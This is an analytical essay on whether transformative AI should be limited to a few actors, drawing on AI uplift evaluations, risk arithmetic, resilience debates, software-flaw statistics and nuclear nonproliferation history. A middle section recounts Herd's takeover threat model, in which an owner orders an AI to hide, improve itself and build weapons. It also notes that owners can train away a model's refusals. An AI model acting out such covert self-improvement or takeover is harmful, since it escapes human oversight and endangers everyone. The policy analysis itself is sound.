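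The latest version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's tests, in which participants used the model on demanding scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the company's earlier Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake small variations on existing work for new ideas.

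These results suggest that AI now saves capable people a lot of time but does not yet supply the judgement that a new weapon would require. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each major release, agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold, but doubted that this kind of testing would identify the decisive model in advance. In an outside review of the evidence on the previous version, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on tests with human participants, which take far longer to run than automated tests.

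Hacking supports premise 2 better than biology does, because an AI system can do the whole job on a computer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that people could use the model's hacking skills to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. On tests such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview, the April version.

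A company that calls its product dangerously capable is also advertising it, so its warnings deserve some caution. If the warnings are right, and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on hacking, the gap AISI estimated, anyone could soon run a similarly dangerous model without safeguards.

Still, no cyberattack has come close to what Bostrom means by devastation. On present evidence, AI helps attackers much more with cyberattacks than with the kinds of attack that are more likely to kill millions. Premise 2 therefore depends mostly on what stronger systems will be able to do. Tests of current systems don't establish it, but they also give little reason to reject it.

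### How the risk grows with the number of actors

If both premises hold, the next thing to know is how many bad actors it would take. Suppose that *N* actors control transformative AI and that each has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each one gets through the year without doing so with probability 1 − *p*. If the actors are independent, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is

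1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Nobody knows the true value of *p*. If it were 0.1 per cent, for example, a typical actor would cause a catastrophe about once in a thousand years.

| Actors in control | Risk in one year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 actors the yearly risk is 63 per cent, and with 500 it is 39 per cent, so removing half of them does not halve the risk. In many years, two or more of the 1,000 would each have caused a catastrophe, so removing one of them would still leave a catastrophe that year. When there are few actors, halving their number almost halves the yearly risk.

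Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding actors. Ten actors over 50 years are as dangerous as 500 actors in one year, because both amount to 500 chances for something to go wrong. This is why Casper writes about "perpetual" risk. To keep the danger below 10 per cent over 50 years at this value of *p*, the world could allow only two actors to control the technology, or ten if it cut each one's yearly chance to about 0.02 per cent.

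Real actors aren't equally dangerous, and this helps the case for exclusivity. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, while the other 990 each have a 0.001 per cent chance. The yearly risk is about 41 per cent. Removing half of the actors at random, including five of the dangerous ones, would leave about 23 per cent. Removing just the ten dangerous actors would leave about 1 per cent, but this requires gatekeepers who can identify them.

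The formula also treats a single actor as enough to cause a catastrophe. That fits a pathogen that kills billions after one release. In the "easy nukes" scenario, each attacker destroys one city, and civilisation falls only because hundreds of them do it. The number of destroyed cities matters most in that case, and half as many attackers would destroy half as many cities.

### Whether the actors are independent

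The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that actors behave independently. Part of *p* is the same for everyone, because it depends on how easy the technology makes it to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody can cause one with transformative AI, and an even chance that each actor's yearly risk is 0.2 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but with 1,000 actors the risk in the first year is 43 per cent instead of 63. If a few years went by without a catastrophe, people would also have good reason to think that nobody can cause one.

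Actors also influence one another. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, everybody would be thinking about it and more people would try it. A war or a spreading ideology could make many actors dangerous in the same year. But actors who fear retaliation or watch each other may be safer together than any of them would be alone. So the formula helps show why small chances add up, but its percentages are not forecasts.

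Careful actors add to the danger too, through a problem called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning developers could each release a powerful system that would do more harm than good. Each decides separately whether to release it, and the system comes out if even one of them is too optimistic. If each developer has a 5 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of ten releases the system is about 40 per cent.

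Nobody in this example is malicious or even unusually careless. Bostrom describes something similar in "easy nukes", where a scientist who disagrees with the ban on nuclear physics publishes the secret alone. The curse is a problem for exclusivity as Casper defines it, because the condition doesn't limit the group's size. Even a group that screened its members as well as possible could become more dangerous as it grew.

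One remedy is for the developers to agree that none of them will release a system unless most of them approve. If the ten developers' mistakes were independent, the chance of six or more making the same one would be below one in 300,000. In practice they would read the same research and share many of the same hopes, so the protection would be much weaker. The agreement also depends on every developer keeping to the vote.

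### Obedient AI in many hands

So far, each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe has been assumed to be fixed. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that the spread of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would itself give people a reason to attack. AGI means AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's.

Herd expects the first such systems to follow their owners' orders, partly because obedience seems easier to build than good values and partly because the people in charge like power. The first owners could try to prevent anyone else from building AGI, which Herd calls a pivotal act. If AI improves fairly slowly, they would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the world, and the attempt might fail or start a nuclear war. If they hold back, more and more people will own systems that can improve themselves. An owner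 could order a system to hide, build factories, make itself more intelligent and develop weapons until it could take over, and whoever did this first would probably win.

Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because players can punish a betrayal in the next round, but a successful attack would leave no next round.

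The first commenter on the post objected that Herd can't claim both that the first attack wins and that pivotal acts are too difficult. A winning attack would itself be a pivotal act, so pivotal acts couldn't be that difficult. If they were, even a successful attacker couldn't stop someone else from building a new AI and taking over.

Herd accepted that the same abilities make both possible, but replied that an act can succeed and still be extremely bloody. Decent owners would put off acting rather than risk mass death. Ruthless owners would hesitate less, so whoever finally acted would tend to be one of the worst. This is a good reply. Owners who would rather live in peace than rule the world do not face a true prisoner's dilemma, because they gain nothing by attacking peaceful neighbours. The danger comes from the few who do want to rule, and from the fear they create in everyone else.

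Another commenter proposed giving AI systems an artificial conscience so that they would refuse vicious orders. Someone replied that people disagree about which values are correct, and that a mistake might be irreversible. A more practical problem for exclusivity is that an owner with a model's weights can often train away its refusals, so the conscience would restrain only owners who chose to keep it.

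Herd's argument depends heavily on secret self-improvement, which nobody has observed. AI already speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reports a METR estimate from November 2026 that AI was making the work inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. But Anthropic has enormous amounts of compute and a large staff, and an owner in hiding would lack most of that. If rapid improvement needs large data centres, other people could notice it, and the first attacker's advantage would shrink.

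After the discussion, Herd came to think that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before it spread, even at some risk. Herd also thought the world might survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a few governments controlling a handful of AGI systems. Herd hoped the first owners would declare a worldwide moratorium on further development, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it. That would be a very strict form of exclusivity, and the rest of the world would have to trust the first owners.

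### Whether the problem is about AI at all

Even if a group kept every bad actor away from transformative AI, somebody might invent another technology that was just as dangerous. The commenter on Casper's post who doubted that the problem was distinctive to AI was making this point. He is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, since he refers to Christiano's 2016 essay *Handling destructive technology* as his own.

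In the essay, Christiano argues that solving the problem of controlling AI is just "delaying the inevitable", because the world will need global coordination in any case. For example, by the arithmetic above, if some later invention gave each of 500 people a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 39 per cent a year, however well the world had guarded its AI.

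Christiano nevertheless thought that work on AI control was worth doing, and he gave one reason in his comment to Casper. He does not think transformative AI automatically brings a catastrophe. If people solve alignment, they gain an unknown amount of time before the next danger, which might be AI that gives people access to destructive physical technology. The longer that danger takes to arrive, the more politics can change.

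In reply, Casper listed AI-specific measures, some of which would make dangerous systems harder to build. Others would prepare governments to detect a company doing something risky with transformative AI and respond quickly, for example with emergency switches for parts of the internet or the financial system.

This answers the suggestion that the AI community should leave the problem to others. It doesn't answer the claim that closing off AI only buys time, and Casper did not say that it did. The value of that time depends partly on the next danger. If that danger is a weapon that people could build only with AI's help, as Christiano thinks possible, keeping bad actors away from AI would also keep them from building the weapon. Closing off AI would not protect against a weapon that people could build without it.

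## Whether better defences could make exclusion unnecessary

Casper's argument for exclusivity depends on its third premise, that nothing else would reliably stop a bad actor who had transformative AI. Better defences would make that premise false if they made attacks fail or kept the damage small enough for civilisation to carry on. People who favour this approach expect powerful AI to reach almost everyone eventually, including bad actors, and want to use the time before then to strengthen possible targets.

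The goal is usually called resilience. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines it, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient hospital would be hard to hack, and its staff could keep treating patients even if it were hacked.

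### Preparing for AI to spread

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the reasoning behind exclusion. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she agrees that AI could make hugely harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that the world is not currently set up to prevent them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep such AI from spreading. In her view, premise 3 describes today's defences, which people can improve.

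Her main reason is that the best model of the day gets more expensive to train each year, while the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly. A government can track the frontier by watching a few giant data centres, but to stop people from getting AI help with making smallpox, it has to watch more and more people as the necessary computing power shrinks. Toner writes that an ability that at first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

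Toner calls the time between an AI ability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they could train the operators of power grids, build the newest AI into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and develop broad-spectrum antivirals. Toner offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and by delaying their spread for a limited time.

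The length of the buffer depends on the attacker. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on hacking applies to someone who can rent servers to run a large model. Someone with only a laptop would have to wait longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, so no other defence remains if someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they estimate that nonproliferation can provide a few months' delay at most. For a longer delay, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already warned in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good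 uses along with bad ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a "normal" technology under human control. They concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. Their case is therefore weakest for the most powerful systems that Casper has in mind.

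In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, adds a political argument for "defensive acceleration". He proposes speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, and he expects easy attack to lead to a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. He also distrusts exclusion because the people at the centre are often the source of the danger.

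### Casper's change of emphasis

In 2022 Casper ranked exclusivity well above resilience. His 2025 essay, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, nearly reverses this ranking. Casper argues that if humanity survives the arrival of highly transformative AI, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely because power rests on complex global structures that resist overthrow, and transformative technologies have consistently spread in the past. Once AI spreads, he considers it almost inevitable that some leading developers will be malicious or reckless. He would therefore prioritise government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparedness.

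This doesn't refute his earlier argument. If one bad entrant was enough to cause a catastrophe in 2022, one is still enough unless the preparations can absorb the attack, and the essay does not show that they could. The essay also considers only two outcomes. It leaves out a third that would be enough for exclusivity, in which a handful of rivals hold the technology and everyone else stays out, roughly as with nuclear weapons.

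Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote the most detailed reply. He objected that Casper was setting institutional work against alignment when the world needs both. If nobody solves alignment, Byrnes wrote, more and more people will get a recipe for building powerful AI that does not care whether humans live or die, and they will profit from using it. Defences designed for human criminals might not cope with such AI. Toner, similarly, is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take over.

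Casper had also argued that a catastrophe would probably not come from people following the best safety practices of the time. Byrnes answered that inventing better precautions for research on dangerous viruses is still worthwhile even though some laboratories take inadequate ones. Casper replied that he did not oppose alignment solutions but thought leading companies gave them too much weight. He added that existing methods were more likely than not good enough already. Byrnes strongly disagreed, because he expects future AI to be much harder to align.

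Another commenter doubted that the challenge is "neverending", arguing that AI systems much smarter than people would transform institutions and solve most of today's coordination problems, so the dangerous period would last a few decades at most. Casper thought this assumed normal institutions would lose control, which he considers unlikely. The commenter answered that institutions would change, as they did with the internet and the spread of democracy. The disagreement affects whether a closed group would need to keep bad actors out for a few decades or indefinitely.

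### One weapon without a defence

Defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose transformative AI makes ten kinds of devastating weapon cheap, and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of finding an adequate defence against each. If those chances are independent, defenders have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding all ten, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one cheap weapon has no adequate defence. If enough people could build that weapon, somebody eventually would. Attackers can also concentrate their money on the weakest point in the defences, or release two pathogens at once.

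This is a serious objection to relying on resilience alone. But such a weapon would also be a problem for exclusion, which would have to keep out every bad actor for as long as there was no defence against it, while the cost of building it fell. Toner admits her own plan could fail, and says she would not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

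Such a weapon is more likely in some domains than in others. Software and engineered pathogens make a useful comparison because defenders can fix weaknesses quickly in software but only slowly against pathogens.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Software should favour defenders, because a developer can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every user. Defenders can also search their own code before anyone else sees it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have found flaws for years on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they became a core part of defence. Even so, in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

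AI has greatly accelerated the search for security flaws. Researchers and companies record publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people searching with AI.

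VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady, so twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Cisco's security unit, Talos, found a smaller increase. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent while published flaws rose by 105 per cent. Any such comparison is rough. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, warns against dividing one count by the other, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates the total.

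So attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but exploitation isn't growing faster than discovery on either measure. Talos also expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the stock of old code. If it does, defenders will have made a lasting gain, provided people repair the flaws AI finds.

The best public record of repairs comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. This work is part of Project Glasswing, which also gives selected defenders early access to the company's strongest models. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

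| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of them may be false alarms. Its ledger of individual findings gives a lower figure for repairs, with 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 reported to maintainers, as Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Depending on which record is right, maintainers had fixed between 4 and 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

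VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between early September and early November but marked only 15 more as fixed. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. The ledger also contains over 1,600 duplicates. VulnCheck takes these as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait, so attackers could find them too.

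As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Big companies seem to cope better. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June, and Talos reported that attackers had exploited only one of them.

Reviewing and fixing flaws is slow human work, and defenders' head start may be too short for it. Anthropic gave defenders its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking, one with similar skills was due between August and November. By early November, maintainers had fixed at most one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, and outside firms had not reviewed most of the candidate flaws.

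Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic notes that much real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that users have patched on only some devices. Researchers usually keep a new flaw private for about 90 days to give maintainers time to fix it. Anthropic plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period puts more pressure on maintainers but leaves less time for someone else to find the flaw in secret.

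The response to Heartbleed, an older emergency, gives some idea of how fast defenders can move. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic, and it could let an attacker read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL's developers released a repair on 7 April 2014, the day the flaw became public. Canada's tax agency shut down its online services, but somebody had already used the flaw to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers. Most of the largest websites installed the repair within days, though some smaller ones stayed vulnerable for years.

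Defenders contained most of the damage, partly because the researchers who found the flaw reported it. Attackers with today's AI would probably exploit such a flaw faster, but defenders can use AI too. Premise 3 therefore looks too strong for software. Attackers will sometimes exploit a flaw before defenders fix it, but most such attacks are survivable and the fix is permanent. The worrying exceptions are power grids and hospitals, which Kapoor and Narayanan count among the systems that are currently under-defended.

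### Engineered pathogens

The human body can't be patched remotely, as software can. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first vaccines to complete large trials reached the public that December. This was very fast by earlier standards, but the virus had already spread around the world.

Some defences work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which air filters are everywhere, pocket devices detect the new virus after a software update, and about 60 per cent of people follow basic advice to wear a mask or stay at home. The outbreak disappears within two months.

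These measures do not have to be close to perfect. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others. If filters prevent half of those infections, two remain. If 60 per cent of infected people then stay at home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8. An outbreak that began with 1,000 cases would produce only about 107 new ones in the tenth round of infection.

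The same measures would contain any virus that each infected person normally passes to fewer than five others. They would fail against one as contagious as measles, which each person typically passes to 12 or more, and somebody designing a weapon might well aim for that. Defenders would then need much better filters or a vaccine ready in weeks.

Defenders could also stop attackers from getting the materials for a biological attack. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that such an attack takes specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information, and they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous substances. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. But they are another form of exclusion, in which suppliers rather than AI companies turn bad actors away. Like any gatekeepers, suppliers can fail to recognise a dangerous customer. An AI system that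 could run a laboratory or find substitutes for restricted materials would also make their job harder.

Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible for pathogens than for software. Current AI seems to help attackers less with pathogens than with software, judging by the laboratory trial in which novices with chatbots did no better than those without, and that leaves some time to prepare. Toner thought in 2025 that the adaptation buffer for known pathogens had already begun.

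### Using the time that exclusion buys

Few of these writers reject exclusion entirely. Toner values the current delay before open models match private ones, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Buterin was most impressed by the objection that AI might arrive before the defences do. If he became convinced that liability laws were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He would want the pause to apply equally to everyone, giving defenders time without creating a privileged group.

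Suppose defenders need *D* months to prepare for a new ability and bad actors get it after *L* months. If *D* is larger than *L*, the world is exposed for *D* − *L* months. If *D* is 24 and *L* is 6, the exposure lasts 18 months. Another six months of exclusion would reduce it to 12 months, and so would finishing the defences six months sooner. But if nobody starts work on the defences until the ability has spread, the world is exposed for the full 24 months, however long the exclusion lasted. Exclusion can also increase *D* if it keeps the strongest AI away from the people building the defences.

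Governments may well waste the time. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that a president can restrict a few AI companies unilaterally, while resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and local organisations. The US government is not good at this. Restrictions also feel satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that created the risk. A government might still invest in resilience out of self-interest, since RAND, an American research organisation, lists managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races in which countries now compete.

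Buterin thinks that a year of work with wartime urgency could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. That may be true of vaccines, filters and software repairs. But urgent work would not help against a weapon that has no defence, and exclusion would then have to last as long as anyone might want to use it.

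## What nuclear weapons show about closed groups

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for restricting who can have a weapon when there is no good defence against it. No country can reliably stop a large missile attack, so since 1945 governments have relied on limiting the number of nuclear states and threatening to retaliate. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than experts once expected. People who want to keep dangerous AI in few hands often cite this record, but scholars disagree about what kept the number low, and an AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

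### The plan that failed and the treaty that followed

In 1946 the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons and offered to give them up under certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control uranium supplies and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. No great power could veto the punishment of states that cheated, and the Americans would destroy their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. According to Lumen Learning's course text *Nuclear Proliferation*, the plan had wide international support but never got out of committee because the Soviet Union intended to veto it.

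*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. Herd hopes the first owners of AGI would declare a worldwide moratorium, but rivals could object to it for the same reason.

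President Eisenhower took a different approach in 1953 with "Atoms for Peace", which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. In 1957 it led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear power and tries to detect its military use. Thousands of foreign scientists trained in nuclear science under the programme, and many later worked on secret weapons programmes at home.

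The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five recognised states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

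Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree on this treaty because by then each could destroy the other, and both gained from stopping nuclear weapons from spreading further. The disarmament promise has caused resentment ever since. Scheinman (2021) describes members divided into rigid camps, with some seeing slow disarmament as a sign of bad faith and others attributing it to relations between the major powers.

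### How the members enforced the bargain

The IAEA's inspectors compare a state's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They check whether a "significant quantity" is missing, meaning enough that somebody might be able to make a bomb from it. The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

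The worst failure came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found a secret Iraqi weapons programme, some of it next door to buildings the IAEA had been visiting. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, cites experts who believe Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. Until then the agency had mainly checked that states' declarations were correct. Afterwards it also tried to check that they were complete, and 133 countries have since accepted an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor at Al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007.

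Supplier states began to coordinate after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 that was made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. In 1975, seven of them formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and two years later they agreed on a list of exports to control.

The treaty has no enforcement arm, so punishing cheats falls to individual governments. Sanctions are hard to judge by the cases in which a government imposed them, because in most of those cases the threat had already failed. If ten states want a bomb and eight drop the idea for fear of losing American aid, the United States will sanction only the two most stubborn, and sanctions will look useless. Nicholas Miller accounts for this in his book *Stopping the Bomb*, and several reviewers in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for security scholars, found his case for US sanctions convincing. One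 observed that, if Miller is right, far more than nine states would have nuclear weapons today without American policy.

The United States also offered protection. Japan, West Germany and South Korea had reasons to want a bomb but relied on American promises to defend them. South Korea did start a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, but gave it up when the United States threatened to withdraw its support. Where neither promises nor threats worked, some governments used force. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

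### How many states tried

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. After India's test, the CIA said that ten more countries had the potential and incentive to build them, according to the history site Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them since.

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate* (2017) found that some 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. The test dates below are from historian Alex Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*.

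| State | First test | Standing under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | Recognised |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Recognised |
| France | 1960 | Recognised, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Recognised, joined in 1992 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Left in 2003 |
| Israel | None confirmed | Never joined |
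| South Africa | None confirmed | Gave up its weapons, joined in 1991 |

South Africa, which had six nuclear weapons, is the only state to have built its own and then given them up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine received assurances from Russia, among others, that its borders would be respected, but Russia later invaded it. Other states may well have concluded that such assurances are worth little.

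By Bleek's count, most countries that launched a nuclear weapons programme succeeded. The group of nuclear states stayed small mainly because most countries never tried to build the weapons, and because 14 of those that considered it went no further. This is a bad sign for excluding anyone from transformative AI, because many of the states without nuclear weapons did not much want them, whereas companies and governments all over the world are already spending heavily to build better AI.

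### Whether the treaty made the difference

Simply comparing members with non-members can't show how much the treaty contributed, because countries chose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* illustrates the problem with imaginary types of country. One has no interest in the bomb and joins because it gives up nothing by doing so. Another wants the bomb, joins reluctantly under pressure from its allies, and then finds that inspections make cheating too risky. Both end up as members without weapons, but the treaty restrains only the second, which has good reason to pretend it was never interested.

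Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 quantitative studies of whether treaty membership is linked to less proliferation. Six found that it was, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In their own 2016 study, they estimated how likely each country was to join in a given year, using what was known about it at the time, and compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. If those rates held for ten years, about 50 per cent of non-members would start a programme, compared with 11 per cent of members.

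This method corrects only for differences that the researchers could measure, and governments hide their wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that the unmeasured differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. But the cases are so few that reclassifying one or two secret programmes can change a result.

Another statistical study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, treats exploring, pursuing, acquiring and abandoning nuclear weapons as separate stages. It found that the nonproliferation regime discourages states from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. It also found that states with "latency", meaning the technical ability to build a bomb later, are more likely to pursue one and more likely to stop, since they could restart. Kaplow, in *Signing Away the Bomb*, likewise concludes that the treaty slowed proliferation,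 but that it encouraged latency and its members punished violators inconsistently.

The evidence suggests that the treaty helped, though nobody can separate its effect cleanly from those of American sanctions and guarantees. The finding about existing programmes is discouraging for AI, because by the time governments agree on a treaty, many of the actors they want to exclude may already have a programme.

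### How the technology leaked

Klaus Fuchs and other spies began passing designs from the American wartime project to the Soviet Union before the first bomb was built, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In Hatz's review, Ord takes this as a warning that even an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would probably leak its key ideas. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end.

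India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both but waived nearly all of them by the end of the year. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The leak most relevant to AI came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, and his business partners. In the 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a company that enriched uranium. He took designs for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the useful form of uranium, back to Pakistan and used them to build the country's enrichment programme. From the 1980s, his network sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with help from private firms and middlemen in several countries. Libya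 also received plans for a bomb. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

Export controls failed to stop a determined insider from copying centrifuge technology and selling it for well over a decade. But Libya, which had oil money, designs and crates of components, never got a centrifuge plant working and gave up its programme in December 2003. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb still required making thousands of precise machines and running them for months. An outsider who bought the weights of an AI model would be much further along, because they would need only enough chips to run it.

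### The treaty in 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the dispute that did most to prevent agreement. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. The conference president called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

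Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue. This makes the failures look less like a collapse of the treaty. Many observers had already given up hope of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons after the first review conference in 1975, but no state has joined the nuclear group since 2006.

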